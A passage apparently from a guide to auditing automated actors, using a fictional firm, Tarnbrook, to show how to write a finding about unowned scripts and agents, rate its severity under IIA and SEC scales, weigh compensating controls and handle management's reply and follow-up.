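| Effect | For 87 actors, no current employee has a recorded duty to check or stop them. One of the 87, the cleanup script, deleted the only copy of the disputes team's evidence in 2025. Thirty others could make changes that their owners never intended to allow. |
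| Remedy | By 31 January 2027, the head of engineering will find an owner for each of the 22 most dangerous actors and correct its permissions, or switch it off, and will make the scheduler and cloud account refuse unregistered automation. By the same date, the head of personnel will add owned actors to the procedure for leavers, and the security team's lead will start checking the permissions of every new service account. The head of engineering will deal with the other 95 actors by 31 March 2027. |
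| Action already taken | On 2 October 2026, the platform team's lead approved a record for the cleanup script. The team has since narrowed the script's permissions. |

The last row is there because the IIA requires auditors to acknowledge anything management has done before the report comes out.

The cause is the hardest part to write. The IIA describes a simple method, which is to keep asking why the gap exists. Twenty-seven actors had no current owner because people had left. Those departures caused a problem because the procedure for leavers didn't mention automation, an omission that arose because nobody had told the personnel department that employees could own any. "Staff turnover" would have been a poor answer, since no firm can stop people leaving.

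COSO adds several causes more specific to AI, including poorly written instructions, incorrect settings, and a vendor's change to its model, so an auditor who concludes only that "the agent made a mistake" has not yet found the cause.

A remedy that corrects the condition but ignores the cause can look effective. The head of engineering could become the owner of all 87 actors in an afternoon, and the next nightly report would show 87 fewer missing owners. But she couldn't oversee them all, and new unregistered actors would keep appearing.

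### How serious is it?

The IIA tells auditors to judge a finding by how likely the risk is and how much harm it could do, taking existing controls into account. Each firm's head of audit decides how to rank findings. The overall conclusion might use a scale such as satisfactory, partially satisfactory, needs improvement and unsatisfactory. Tarnbrook's auditors rate this finding high priority because one of the failures has already destroyed customers' evidence and 22 of the actors could do serious damage.

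Companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission use a separate scale for controls over financial reporting. It has three grades:

- A deficiency exists when a control's design or operation doesn't allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or detect errors in the accounts in good time.
- A significant deficiency is important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting, but is less severe than a material weakness.
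- A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material error in its accounts in good time. An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

A company with even one material weakness can't conclude that its controls over financial reporting are effective, and it must disclose the weakness. A weakness is judged by the errors it could allow, so a company can have a material weakness even if its accounts contain no errors. Several smaller deficiencies can together amount to a material weakness.

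The scale covers only financial reporting. An unowned script that deletes test disks might be a serious operational problem but fall outside the scale. The same gap in a script that calculates revenue could be a material weakness.

Suppose Tarnbrook were subject to the US rules, and an automated job posted $40 million a year in fees to its accounts. The job's owner has left, and the account it runs under can change the fee rates as well as post the fees. The auditors consider an error of $1 million material. Whether this is a material weakness depends largely on whether another control compensates for the gap.

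| Other control | Largest error it could miss | Does it compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | No |
| A manager investigates if annual fees differ from the budget by more than 5% | About $2 million | No |
| Finance compares fees with bank receipts every day and investigates any difference over $1,000 | About $250,000 a year, if it missed $1,000 on each of 250 working days | Probably |

The manager's review isn't precise enough to catch an error of $1 million. The daily comparison is, provided that somebody actually does it, so the auditors have to test it as well. Even then, the comparison only makes the deficiency less severe, because the job still has no owner and too many permissions.

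The cleanup script's snapshots similarly compensate for the lack of individual approval, because the firm has 100 days to restore a disk. But somebody still has to notice the loss and know whom to ask, so the snapshots don't make up for a missing owner. An auditor would want to see the team restore a disk before relying much on them.

### Management's reply and the follow-up

Managers often dispute part of a finding, sometimes with good reason. Tarnbrook's head of engineering accepts that 87 actors lack a current owner, but she objects to the 30 exceptions for excess permissions because the text comparison may have produced some false alarms.

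The IIA requires a set procedure for such disagreements, so that both sides can explain their positions and reach a resolution. If they can't agree, the report can include a statement from each. Here, the auditors offer to remove any of the 30 exceptions for which engineering can show that the account stays within its limits. Until then they remain open, and the report notes the objection.

Managers can also accept a risk instead of reducing it, for example when replacing an old reporting job might cost more than any damage the job could do. That is management's decision, but the head of audit has to take it to the board if the risk seems greater than the firm is willing to bear. If the decision is recorded, a later investigator can also see who made it.

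The auditors return after the deadlines to see whether the remedies work. As well as rechecking the 117 actors, they look at automation created since the audit and at employees who have left since then, because a team could correct 117 records without changing how it works. If someone who owned six scripts resigned in February, all six should have a new owner who can stop them.
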